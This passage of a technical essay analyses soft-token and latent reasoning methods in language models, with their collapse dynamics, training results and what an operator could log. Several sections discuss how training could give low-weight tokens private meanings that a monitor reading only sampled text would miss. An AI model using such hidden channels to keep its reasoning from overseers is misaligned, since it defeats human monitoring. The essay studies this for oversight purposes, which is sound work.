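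q_w(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w × q_B(y)^(1−w)

where q_A and q_B are the predictions after A and after B. This is a geometric mixture, rescaled to sum to one. Averaging the two predictions in the ordinary way would give wq_A(y) + (1 − w)q_B(y).

Statisticians use the same formula to combine forecasts and call it logarithmic pooling. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%, but the logarithmic pool is about 3%, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calculates. An outcome that either forecaster nearly rules out stays unlikely, however much the other favours it.

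A geometric mixture can also make an answer the most likely one when it is not the most likely under either word alone. When Marro and colleagues asked for the most common colour of their blended fruit, Llama 3's answer changed from "red" to "green" to "yellow" as the blend shifted. They interpret this as the model having a concept of a fruit between the two being blended. The softmax may offer a simpler explanation. Suppose that "apples" gives 60% red, 38% green and 2% yellow, and "bananas" gives 1% red, 14% green and 85% yellow. An ordinary average with equal weights puts green last, at 26%. A geometric mixture with equal weights puts it first, at 53%, because green is the only colour that is reasonably likely under both words. A reader who saw half "apples" and half "bananas" in the log, and knew what each would lead to alone, could still predict the wrong answer.

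Some of the 99.5% in the colour test may have the same cause. If each pure word gave its own colour a lead of 10 in the output scores, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, perfectly linear layers would still turn a mixture of half red and a quarter each of two other colours into 86% red. Backour's measurements of hidden states are therefore better evidence about the layers than the model's answers are.

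### The loop from one soft token to the next

With soft tokens, the distorted prediction becomes the next input, so the distortion can build up. Backour analyses the simplest case, a vocabulary of two words, A ("left") and B ("right"), with weight w on "left". The quantity u = 2w − 1 is easier to track than w. It is 1 for pure "left", 0 for an even mixture and −1 for pure "right".

Let Δ_A be the log-odds of "left" against "right" in the prediction after pure "left", and Δ_B the same log-odds after pure "right". Two combinations of them determine what happens:

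L = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2

b = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2

The coupling L measures how differently the two words affect the next prediction. The field b is a tilt towards one word that both predictions share. If the layers average perfectly, the log-odds after a mixture are wΔ_A + (1 − w)Δ_B. Substituting w = (1 + u)/2 turns this into b + Lu. The softmax converts log-odds x into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the new value of u is

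u′ = 2/(1 + e^(−(b + Lu))) − 1 = tanh((b + Lu)/2)

Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

When b is zero and the mixture is nearly even, u′ is about (L/2)u, because tanh(x) is almost equal to x for small x. Each step therefore increases the imbalance if L is above 2 and reduces it if L is below 2. When L is exactly 2, an input of either word alone gives that word a probability of 88% at the next step. The table tracks three mixtures, with the weight on "left" listed first.

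| Step | L = 4, from 55/45 | L = 1, from 70/30 | L = 1, from 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 40/60 |
| 2 | 69/31 | 55/45 | 45/55 |
| 3 | 82/18 | 52/48 | 48/52 |
| 4 | 93/7 | 51/49 | 49/51 |
| 5 | 97/3 | 51/49 | 49/51 |

With L = 4 the mixture settles at about 98/2, and with L = 8 the minority word keeps less than 0.05%. In real text the coupling changes from step to step, but Backour proves that the pattern still holds. If b is zero and L never falls below a bound greater than 2, the leading word stays ahead, and its eventual lead is at least as large as if L were constant at that bound. If L is never negative and stays below a bound less than 2, the influence of the starting mixture shrinks at least geometrically.

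In the first case, "left" rises from 55% to 97% in five steps only because the softmax takes its own output as input. Ordinary averaging of the predictions would leave the weights at about 54/46 after the same five steps. A reader who saw the rise might conclude that the model had found a reason to prefer "left", but the calculation includes no such reason.

A persistent tilt can reverse which word leads. With L = 4 and b = −0.5, the 55/45 mixture becomes 14/86 after three steps, so the top word at an undecided step may not be the one the mixture collapses onto.

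When the coupling is low, two words keep substantial weight in the log, but mixtures that started at 70/30 and 30/70 soon have almost the same weights. The model may look as if it is still considering both options, but a reader can't tell from the later entries which one it originally preferred. A steady tilt makes this loss of information harder to notice. With L = 1 and b = 0.2, the current context brings every starting mixture to near 60/40, which a reader could mistake for a mild preference carried over from earlier steps.

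The softmax doesn't cause this second failure. With L = 1, ordinary averaging would also take 70/30 to 52/48 in three steps, because "left" and "right" lead to similar predictions. The loss may be smaller than the equation implies, because later steps can still use the earlier mixtures through the key-value cache.

### The coupling in real models

Backour measured L and b by following two continuations of each of the 1,000 questions for 50 steps, in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. At every step, the model processed each branch's word separately and continued that branch with the most probable next word. The software then simulated the mixing by averaging the two sets of output scores, applying the softmax, and taking the relative probability of the two new words as the next mixture weight. The layers therefore could not distort the newest mixture.

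The median coupling was above 2 for most of the 50 steps in both models, and the median size of b was much smaller. Mixtures that began just above and just below an even split quickly moved to opposite extremes. The softmax and the loop were enough to produce collapse without the layers.

Part of this follows from the method. Each branch's new word is by definition the one that branch gives the highest probability, so L can't be negative and b can't be larger than L. The coupling also usually exceeds 2, which the method doesn't guarantee, but this was found on an unusual kind of text. The prompts call for one-word answers, and the researcher's template closes the reasoning section before the model begins, so these are not chains of thought. *The Illusion of Superposition?* found that in actual reasoning, the two leading words are often alternative wordings or punctuation marks. Such words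 may lead to more similar predictions, so the coupling at those steps could be well below 2.

Raising the temperature of the softmax weakens the coupling. A temperature of τ divides the scores by τ, which changes L to L/τ. Backour applied a range of temperatures to the recorded couplings and ran the equation from starting mixtures of 75/25 and 25/75. At low temperatures the two mixtures moved towards opposite words, and at high temperatures they merged at an even split. The switch between these outcomes came near L/τ = 2. Because the test reused the equation, it shows that the threshold still works when the coupling varies as it does in real text, but not how a model would behave if it received the mixtures.

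Soft Thinking does the opposite. By this equation, any coupling above 1.2 would amplify the leading word at its temperature of 0.6.

### What it would take to keep the weights steady

No single temperature can preserve all mixtures, since it would replace one failure with the other. A correction could instead change each mixture before the model receives it, so that the output matches the original weights. In the two-word equation, the input that returns u is (2 artanh(u) − b)/L. To keep a mixture at 70/30 when L = 4, the software would have to feed in about 61/39 if b = 0, or 54/46 if b = 0.5. With b = 0, the input would have to be 92/8 at L = 1, and no mixture of the two words would work at L = 0.5, because "left" would need more than 100% of the weight.

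The correction therefore depends on the context, and Backour proves a lower limit on how many numbers about the context it needs. A mixture of K words can be described by K − 1 numbers, the logarithms of each word's weight relative to the last word's. If small changes in the context can shift all K − 1 of these independently, a correction that holds even one mixture steady must cancel every shift, which requires at least K − 1 numbers about the context. If the context can shift the output in only m independent directions, the limit is m.

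Soft Thinking's largest mixtures contain 15 words, so the limit would be 14 numbers per step. The true requirement could be lower, because Backour did not measure how many directions the context shifts a real model's mixtures in. Even 14 numbers is few compared with the thousands of coordinates in a hidden state, so the amount of information is not itself a serious obstacle. It is harder to work out which features of the context matter and how to use them.

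Existing fixes don't achieve this. Backour describes both SeLaR and Mixture of Inputs as attempts to limit the coupling without blurring the mixture. The description fits SeLaR, which pushes the input away from the leading word. But Fu and Luo calculate the size of the push from the mixture weights alone, so two contexts with the same weights get the same size of push even if they need different corrections. Mixture of Inputs instead gives most of the weight to the sampled word, which limits the influence of the alternatives from the start.

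The models in these experiments were pretrained on ordinary text, which did not train them to keep a mixture's weights steady. Training on soft tokens could change both how the layers process a mixture and how strongly its words compete at the next step, so the CALIB scores and measured couplings may not apply to models trained that way.

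## What changes when models are trained with soft tokens

Pretrained models mostly follow the highest-weighted word in a mixture, but training on soft tokens will teach a model to use the whole mixture if that leads to better answers. Training could also change what the smaller weights mean.

### What the reward leaves free

Most methods for training with soft tokens use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, software checks the final answers, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether the words in a mixture keep their ordinary meanings. If a 2% share of "banana" happens to make the model recheck a sum, and rechecking leads to more correct answers, training will reinforce that share in arithmetic problems. A log would record the word and its weight correctly, but a reader wouldn't know what the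 word was for.

Korbak and colleagues warn that tokens in ordinary text can also take on private meanings, but sampling provides a partial safeguard. A word with a 2% probability affects later reasoning only when the model samples it, about once in 50 attempts, and it then appears in the transcript. In a soft token, the word's 2% share enters the model on every attempt, and a top-1 transcript never shows it.

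Some features of training work against this drift in meaning. The model still uses the same embeddings when it writes its answers as text, so distorting the embeddings would damage the answers. Many training methods also penalise a model for moving its next-token distribution away from the original model's, but the penalty can be weak. Zheng and colleagues multiply the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions by 0.001. Moving 3% of the probability onto a token that the original model gave 0.01% would incur a penalty of about 0.00014, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

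This argument shows only that drift could happen. The main experiments on these methods don't test for drift directly, but some of them show whether a trained model needs its mixtures and which words the mixtures contain.

### What a mixture could do in theory

The theoretical case for using a whole mixture comes from search problems. One example is graph reachability, the problem of determining whether a chain of one-way links leads from one node to another. Breadth-first search solves it by keeping track of the nodes found so far and the newest of them, called the frontier. At each step, it follows every link out of the frontier, and any nodes it hasn't already found become the new frontier. A model reasoning in text has to write out the frontier one node at a time, whereas a single vector can be the average of the embeddings of all the frontier nodes.

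*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu et al., 2025) proved that reasoning with superpositions can save many steps. According to *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, it showed that a two-layer Transformer with continuous thoughts can solve reachability on a graph of size n in a number of steps proportional to n, compared with n² for ordinary tokens. The small models that Zhu and colleagues trained did learn such superpositions.

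*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every step of a breadth-first search, there is a vector that contains both F and U and depends only on the previous vector and the graph. The proof does not show that training will produce such vectors.

Gozeten and colleagues had earlier developed CoT2, another method for reasoning with continuous tokens, and tested it on a small search problem. The model receives a list of numbers and must put a plus or minus sign before each to get the smallest total that is not negative. With 3, 5 and 7, the running total is 3 or −3 after the first number and 8, 2, −2 or −8 after the second. After the third there are eight possible totals, and the answer is 3 + 5 − 7 = 1. After each number, a single continuous token could hold all the totals possible so far.

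Suleymanzade and colleagues compared several methods on this task and on a version of the Game of 24, in which the goal is to determine whether five small numbers can be combined from left to right to make 24.

| Method | Plus or minus signs | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Written reasoning | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Coconut | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| CoT2 | 98.9% | 85.0% |
| MUX | 99.6% | 88.7% |

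The continuous methods did much better than written reasoning on the first task, but CoT2's lead on the second was only 0.7 points, and Coconut fell behind. Both tasks also have a small set of possible states that a model can represent with a few tokens, while the steps of an open-ended argument have no such set.

If a model did search this way with soft tokens, a full log would be very informative, because it would list the nodes on the search frontier with roughly equal weights. A transcript showing only the top token at each step could jump between branches, as in the maze example.

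### Adding noise to the vector

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ, but plain Soft Thinking produces the same soft tokens every time. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* therefore adds Gaussian noise to the averaged embedding h. The model receives h̃ = h + σN(0, I), where σ is the size of the noise. The paper sets σ to about a third of the typical size of an embedding and computes h at a temperature of 0.5.

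The log-probability of a noisy vector, apart from a constant, is

log π(h̃) = −‖h̃ − h‖² / (2σ²)

When an attempt earns more reward than the average of the other attempts at the same problem, training moves the model's mixture towards the noisy vector that the model received, and when it earns less, away from that vector. This avoids tracing the effect of every soft token through the whole chain, a computation that had limited Coconut to six latent steps. The researchers could train on chains of up to 512 soft tokens without any worked solutions.

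They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, then ran each model with both kinds of token. The table shows some results for models trained with soft tokens. In both columns, the model reasoned without noise or sampling. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and DeepScaleR is a larger collection of maths problems.

| Model and training problems | Test | Run with ordinary tokens | Run with soft tokens |
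|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 77.2% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3B, MATH | MATH500 | 44.5% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | MATH500 | 44.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | MATH500 | 54.7% | 54.7% |

Across all 15 combinations of soft-trained model and test, ordinary tokens did better than soft tokens in 12, equally well in two and worse in one. The average difference was 1.1 points. The models did not depend on the smaller weights, since average accuracy did not fall when the software removed them. The soft runs may still have used those weights to some extent, but an operator could deploy such a model with ordinary tokens and get a complete text transcript of its reasoning.

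A second comparison suggests that the mixtures mattered little even during training. The researchers also trained models with "fuzzy" tokens, which use a temperature of 0.0001, so each mixture is almost exactly one word's embedding and nearly all the variation comes from the noise. For Llama 3B trained and tested on GSM8K, accuracy on one attempt was 77.2% after soft training, 76.7% after fuzzy training and 75.9% after ordinary training. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) was 97.9%, 97.4% and 94.1%, respectively. It was 96.8% before any of this training, so the noisy methods mainly kept a variety of solutions that ordinary training lost.

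Soft training changed the models less in other ways too. After soft training, the entropy of the next-token distribution stayed close to the original model's throughout the chain, while ordinary training lowered it substantially in runs with sampling. On ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to the training, Llama 3B's average loss on the correct answer rose from 2.86 to 3.19 after ordinary training on MATH, but only to 2.92 after soft training. Models that changed so little probably had little chance to develop private meanings, though longer training might give them more of a chance.

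The paper doesn't show any mixtures from the trained models. During training, the software kept a top-1 transcript and ended the reasoning once the transcript contained "The final answer is:". If the phrase hadn't appeared by the length limit, the software added it. Ending early therefore required one readable phrase in the transcript, but the rest didn't have to make sense.

### Training with noisy weights

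Gaussian noise almost always produces a vector that matches no mixture of a few tokens. In the toy model, every mixture of "left" and "right" lies on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and adding random two-dimensional noise almost certainly moves it off that line. Zheng and colleagues also object that you can't tell from the training signal which token's probability helped, since many distributions share the same average.

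Their method, SofT-GRPO, adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities of at most five tokens before mixing, as Wu and colleagues had done without training. Every state is then a true mixture of those tokens. The training signal acts on the tokens' probabilities directly. If token i has probability pᵢ and receives noise εᵢ, then after a better-than-average attempt training pushes log pᵢ up or down in proportion to

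1 − e^(−εᵢ)

This formula holds as long as the model has not changed since it made the attempt. In the earlier example, the noise values for the three words were 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, so the pushes are +0.18, +0.78 and −0.35. After a worse-than-average attempt, the signs reverse.

The size of the push on a word depends on the noise, not on the word's weight in the mixture. Over many attempts, the pushes cancel out if the word's noise has no effect on the answer. If a small weight consistently helps, the pushes don't cancel, and training reinforces that weight. This is how a low-weight word could acquire a use unrelated to its meaning.

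In practice, one word usually gets nearly all the weight in a SofT-GRPO mixture. Zheng and colleagues use a Gumbel temperature of 0.1, while Wu and colleagues use 0.5. The lower temperature raises the second word's weight in the example from 77% to 99.8%. When two words are equally likely, one of them gets more than 90% of the weight in about 89% of draws at a temperature of 0.1, compared with half of draws at 0.5.

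Training collapsed when the researchers made the mixtures softer, either by raising the Gumbel temperature to 0.25 or by no longer removing the least likely 5% of the distribution. They attribute both failures to mixtures the model could no longer interpret. The version that works is close to ordinary sampling, so its top-1 transcript captures almost all of the input at most steps.

Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five maths benchmarks, training with SofT-GRPO beat the same kind of reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens. The average gain was 0.13 points on one attempt and 2.19 points when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough (pass@32). As in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, the benefit was mostly in the variety of solutions.

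Zheng and colleagues do not report how their soft-trained models perform with ordinary tokens, so we can't tell whether those models need the remaining weight. When they tested models trained with ordinary tokens on soft tokens, performance stayed about the same in two cases, and average accuracy fell from 61.3% to 60.3% in the third.

There are some signs that training changed the distributions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell to nearly zero with ordinary training but stayed level or rose with SofT-GRPO. After finding a mixture led by "No" and "Yeah" in the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's output, the researchers searched the untrained model's output on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems for a similar one. They found none and concluded that training had probably produced the mixture. But one example from a noisy process is weak evidence,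 and the words in that mixture seem to have kept their usual meanings.

### Mixing two or three tokens

In *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, Jain and Rappazzo (2025) usually mix only two tokens at each step. One version of their method takes the two most probable tokens and draws random weights for them from a Dirichlet distribution. The other samples two different tokens and weights them by their probabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by rewarding correct answers to puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of tasks that software can generate and mark.

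The effect depended heavily on the task. The table shows accuracy after training with ten attempts per problem.

| Task | Ordinary tokens | Random weights | Two sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integration | 43.6% | 57.5% | 73.8% |
| Family relationships | 43.2% | 47.0% | 55.7% |
| Graph colouring | 25.2% | 36.1% | 23.2% |
| Number sequences | 61.0% | 38.9% | 50.7% |
| Self-reference | 30.4% | 24.5% | 16.2% |

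Jain and Rappazzo suggest that mixing hurt performance on some tasks because those tasks require exact steps, which lingering uncertainty disrupts. On the standard benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500, mixing helped by only 1% to 2%. Jain and Rappazzo report the best checkpoint from each run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. Some scores for the two-token version varied by more than 12 points between runs, but this variation is too small to explain the gain on integration.

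The researchers attribute the gains partly to higher entropy, which they measured in the hidden states, not in the mixtures. They put the hidden states from successive steps into a matrix Z, with one row per step, calculated the eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ, scaled them to sum to one, and computed the entropy as −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ. This is zero if every step has the same hidden state, and log n if the n hidden states have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The entropy was generally higher with mixtures, and the gap grew as the reasoning went on.

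This shows that the hidden states varied more from step to step, but not that any one state held several options. The entropy was also unusually high on the self-reference puzzles, where mixing hurt performance most relative to ordinary tokens, so high entropy can also be a sign of confusion.

The printed words are more informative when models are trained with soft tokens. For one family-relationship puzzle, Jain and Rappazzo show the two tokens and their weights at several points in training. The pairs include "father" and "son", and "Margaret" and "Matthew". These are different possible facts about the family, unlike the prepositions and punctuation marks that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found in QwQ-32B. From a two-word log, a reader could see what the model was undecided about, but not whether it went on to work out both possibilities. Testing that would require changing the tokens' weights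 and watching the effect.

Jain and Rappazzo acknowledge that mixtures make it hard to reward the quality of the reasoning itself, because a judge needs coherent text. They suggest sampling one token from each mixture and rewarding the resulting text. But that reward would mostly train the model to make the sampled text look good, and the unsampled part of each mixture could still serve another purpose. A monitor that reads only the sampled text would also miss what the unsampled part does.

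*Multiplex Thinking* builds each state by drawing K tokens independently from the model's distribution, allowing repeats, and merging their embeddings into one vector. The main experiments use K = 3. With the earlier probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, all three samples agree 24% of the time and all three differ 11% of the time. If the leading word has a probability of 99%, all three agree 97% of the time, and the state is then an ordinary token.

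The probability of a merged token is the product of the probabilities of its samples, so ordinary reinforcement learning works without adding noise. The researchers trained two DeepSeek models on maths problems for 300 steps. There was no penalty for drifting from the original distribution, but the run was short.

Training added little to the effect of the mixtures. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

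| | Ordinary tokens | Three merged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8% | 40.5% |
| After training | 37.7% | 41.6% |

Merging tokens without any training accounted for 4.7 of the 5.8 points between the lowest and highest scores. Merging probably produced part of this gain by shortening responses, so that more of them could finish within the limit of 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit to 5,120 increased the untrained model's score with ordinary tokens from 35.8% to 39.6%. The same model solved 15.7% of AIME 2024 problems under the 4,096-token limit, but 55.7% when Zheng and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens.

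Over training, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell by 9.4% with ordinary tokens, 6.0% with three merged tokens and 7.1% with six, so merging more tokens did not steadily preserve more uncertainty. The main results include no test of a model trained with merged tokens and then run with ordinary ones. The ordinary-token baseline (K = 1) is a separately trained model, so comparing against it can't show whether the merged-token model depends on its extra samples.

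The researchers show a trajectory in which the merged words are legible and often interchangeable, such as "occupied" with "used" and "ways" with "arrangements". They describe the steps where samples differ as decision points, but many of these look more like choices of wording, which a reader could safely ignore.

### Learning mixtures from written solutions

Latent-SFT, the method of Deng and colleagues, trains a model on worked solutions instead of by trial and error. It cuts each solution into pieces of two or four tokens. After each piece, an encoder produces a hidden state, and a softmax turns that state into a mixture of word embeddings. The model learns to write the rest of the solution from the question and the mixtures so far, without seeing the earlier text. In a second stage, the model learns to produce the mixtures itself by matching the encoder's distributions, with Gumbel noise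 added to the targets.

With pieces of two tokens, Latent-SFT shortened the reasoning of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from an average of 56.5 steps to 10.3 on four sets of school maths problems. Average accuracy rose from 53.8% to 55.8%, but it was 47.7% when the researchers used raw hidden states instead of mixtures. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 79.8% on MATH500 with Latent-SFT and 73.8% with written reasoning. However, the written chains were limited to about 4,000 tokens and averaged 4,016 on AIME 2024, so most of those probably reached the limit before finishing.

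The shorter chains do seem to help the model solve problems. The 1-billion-parameter model trained with Latent-SFT solved 52.4% of GSM8K problems, while Suleymanzade and colleagues list 30.9% for the same base model trained to answer immediately. But the two figures come from different training set-ups, and Deng and colleagues don't report any tests in which they deleted the latent steps or replaced them with their top words.

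Their evidence for superposition comes from the mixtures themselves. They used GPT-5 to write alternative solutions to the GSM8K test problems and measured how much weight the mixtures gave to the tokens of each solution. Each solution's score is the average logarithm of this weight across the steps. A softmax turns the scores into shares Pₘ, and the effective number of paths is

N = exp(−Σ Pₘ log Pₘ)

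The value is near 1 when one solution dominates and 4 when four solutions are equally supported. The researchers took values above 1.7 as a sign of parallel reasoning, and the average was between 3 and 4.

A high N could reflect vagueness rather than superposition. If a mixture spread its weight evenly over all digits and symbols, every solution would get similar support and N would be close to its maximum. The alternative solutions to one problem also share many numbers. In another test, more than one of the tokens in each compressed piece usually appeared among the mixture's leading candidates. But the researchers counted up to 300 candidates, and the solutions consist mostly of digits and arithmetic symbols, many of which could appear in such a long list at any step.

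Latent-SFT's training explains how it could produce the puzzling top-1 transcript with "9218". Each mixture has to help the model write what comes next, but it doesn't have to match the words in the piece it replaces. The encoder can learn any code that works, within the limits of a fixed embedding table. Latent-SFT is the best evidence here that training can make states useful without making them readable as words, although a single printed example can't show how often this happens.

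MUX addresses the problem by specifying the code in advance. Suleymanzade and colleagues train each latent state so that the output layer maps it to a weighted sum of the words in one piece of a written solution. Each weight is 0.9 times the one before. For the piece "5+3=8", the five symbols get weights of about 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16%, so their order is clear from the weights. In "3+3=6", "3" gets the combined weight of the first and third positions, about 44%. No other set of positions has exactly that total, so a reader who knows the rule can recover the order.

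Here 24% indicates position, not confidence. The code applies only as far as the model has learned to match its targets. When MUX runs, it feeds the hidden state itself into the next step, so the decoded words are not a complete record of what that step receives.

### What an operator could log

These designs differ greatly in how much an operator would have to store to know exactly what entered the model.

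| What enters at each step | Complete record | What a top-1 transcript omits |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture with Gaussian noise | The whole vector | The other words and the noise |
| Up to five tokens with Gumbel noise (SofT-GRPO) | The tokens and their final weights | Usually very little at a temperature of 0.1 |
| Two tokens with random or probability weights | The tokens and their weights | One word and the balance between the two |
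| Three sampled tokens | The three tokens, if the software averages them equally | Up to two words |
| Full mixture learned from solutions (Latent-SFT) | All the weights, or the whole vector | Potentially most of the input |

Storing the random seed would let an operator replay a run of any of the noisy methods, but it wouldn't make the run easier to read. For Gaussian noise, the simplest solution is to add it only during training and run the model with ordinary tokens afterwards.

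If a model does need mixtures when it runs, mixtures of sampled tokens are the easiest to log. A rare word can affect the next step only if the model samples it, in which case it appears in the record. This restores most of the safeguard that ordinary text has. By default, *Multiplex Thinking* weights the samples by the model's probabilities, which leaves some information in those weights. Giving every sample equal weight removed that information with a negligible loss of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.3% with equal weights and 41.6% with probability weights, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better with equal weights.

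Even a complete record doesn't show whether a word has acquired a private meaning. Researchers could test for this by replacing a sampled word with a synonym. If the model reads the word in its ordinary sense, its later reasoning should barely change, but a private meaning would probably be lost.

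## How readable reasoning states are once they need not be mixtures of words

Researchers can swap a word for its synonym only if the reasoning state contains words. Several newer methods loosen the requirement that states be made of words, and Coconut never had it. Software can still print the word nearest to a vector, as Khashabi and colleagues did for trained prompts, but the output doesn't show how the vector differs from that word. How much the difference matters depends largely on what the vectors were trained to do.

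### A sampled word with a gated mixture

In *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe HRPO (hybrid reasoning policy optimisation), which stays close to ordinary text. At each reasoning step the model samples a token as usual. The software also forms a mixture of embeddings, much as Soft Thinking does, and a learned gate controls how much of it joins the sampled token's embedding. If ê is that embedding and m is the mixture, the next input is

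e = a ⊙ ê + √(1 − a²) ⊙ (i ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Small trained layers compute a and i from the sampled token's embedding, and the entries of both lie between 0 and 1. Where a is 1, the coordinate comes entirely from the sampled word. The mixture's coefficient can be as high as 0.14 where a is 0.99 and 0.31 where a is 0.95.

The resulting input usually lies outside the convex hull of the word embeddings. The software divides the probabilities by the length of the vector they form, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15, which sum to 1.47 instead of 1. Each coordinate also has its own gate, so a word might supply 10% of one coordinate and 30% of another. No single list of percentages therefore describes the input. An operator who stores the sampled token and the full distribution can still rebuild the input exactly, because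 the same token always produces the same gate values.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without the gate. The model wrote nonsense and earned no reward when they fed back raw hidden states. With only the mixture fed back, its reward stayed close to HRPO's for a few hundred steps, then collapsed and recovered slowly. HRPO avoids this by starting with the gate almost closed, so early inputs are nearly ordinary embeddings.

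The mixture's share rose steadily in every training run that Yue and colleagues plotted. But they had chosen a strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, partly because it opens the gate, so the rise may not mean that the model was learning to rely on the mixture. The gain in accuracy was modest. On five science and maths benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7%, compared with 60.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but the higher figure uses the best starting range of the gate for each benchmark. With one range for all five, the average was between 60.8% and 61.4%.

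The sampled tokens form a transcript, and many of the published examples are easy to follow. Some switch between English and Chinese or print odd tokens in place of line breaks. In one, the model drifted from simplifying (7⁻¹)⁻¹ into a remark about how to teach music, yet still answered correctly. After the garbled passage, it printed the marker that ends hybrid reasoning and worked through the problem again in ordinary text. That second attempt explains the correct answer more simply than a calculation the garbled words didn't reflect, so the garbled passage may have contributed nothing. Another transcript is coherent but factually wrong. Asked which of two film directors died first, the model gave wrong dates for both deaths but put them in the right order, so a reader of the transcript would have predicted its answer.

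### A learned basis in place of the vocabulary

*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the arithmetic of soft tokens but changes what the weights refer to. During reasoning, its method, Soft Latent Thinking, replaces the output layer with a smaller matrix of K rows and the embedding table with another. As in SofT-GRPO, Gumbel noise randomises the weights, and the next input is the weighted average of the second matrix's rows. K is 12,288 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 24,576 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both matrices start as copies of the rows for the K tokens that appear most often in mathematical reasoning, and training can then move the rows anywhere. The model still writes its answer with the ordinary output layer.

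Before training, every state is a soft token made from common words. After training, each state is still a weighted average, but of learned vectors. A log might record a 31% weight on row 4,072, which started as "multiply", but the method doesn't guarantee that the row still means "multiply".

The table compares the method with SofT-GRPO, which keeps real word embeddings. The figures are averages over five maths benchmarks.

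| Model | Method | One attempt | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Ordinary text, before training | 58.1% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | SofT-GRPO | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Soft Latent Thinking | 57.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3B | Ordinary text, before training | 25.8% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3B | SofT-GRPO | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3B | Soft Latent Thinking | 26.6% | 60.7% |

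On a single attempt, Soft Latent Thinking is about as accurate as the untrained model, but it does better when only one of 32 attempts has to succeed. Koriagin and colleagues attribute the gain to greater variety between attempts.

The old names may still roughly fit the learned vectors. Koriagin and colleagues describe the change in the two matrices as minimal. When they reset both to their starting values and kept everything else the training had changed, the DeepSeek model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 28.7% to 28.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 80.0% to 76.7%, a difference of one problem. An operator could measure the angle between each learned vector and its starting embedding, but a small angle would not guarantee that the meaning had stayed the same. Khashabi and colleagues found vectors that kept their nearest words but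 made a model perform unrelated tasks.

A safer option is to return to soft tokens over the full vocabulary, which keep each state a mixture of words, and an operator would give up little by doing so. When Koriagin and colleagues gave the trained DeepSeek model these ordinary soft tokens, it scored 29.5% on one attempt at AIME 2024 and the same 80.0% over 32 attempts. On the HumanEval programming problems, the switch raised single-attempt accuracy from 54.0% to 70.0%, because the learned basis had started from mathematical words. The learned basis shortened the reasoning by about 9% on AIME 2024, and each step takes less computation. But that per-step saving applies only to the output layer, and generation as a whole ran about 5% faster.

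### States trained to resemble words

HybridAgent, from Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, has no mixture weights to print. It is a language model that can search the web and run Python code, and it switches between writing text and reasoning in vectors. In latent mode a small network called HybridLink turns the last hidden state h into the next input:

R(h) = h + W₂ σ(W₁h)

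W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The output can be any vector, but training pulls it towards word embeddings.

Zou and colleagues started with 54,000 worked solutions in text. They used other language models and a measure of the model's own uncertainty to select routine steps for latent mode, and left tool calls and key decisions as text. At each latent position, training penalised both the angle and the squared distance between R(h) and the embedding of the word originally there, so each latent step stands for one word. They then trained the model on its own latent outputs, because small errors would otherwise build up over many latent steps.

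The squared-distance penalty makes these states similar to soft tokens, because average squared error is smallest when a prediction equals the mean of the possible targets. If the next word is "left" 73% of the time and "right" 27% of the time, the best output under this penalty is 73% of the embedding for "left" plus 27% of the embedding for "right". This mixture is a soft token, although the software never computes its weights. HybridLink's outputs only approximate it, and the penalty on angles shifts the best output slightly.

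A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, valid formatting and the use of tools. Zou and colleagues freeze HybridLink at this stage, but the layers that produce h keep changing, and no part of the reward keeps the states near words. Researchers would therefore need to measure whether the states stay readable after this stage.

### Two scores for readable states

Zou and colleagues read a latent step by printing the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to R(h). HybridAgent also uses this rule to leave latent mode when the nearest token is the exit marker. The researchers score each unbroken run of latent steps in two ways, using 200 questions from several benchmarks.

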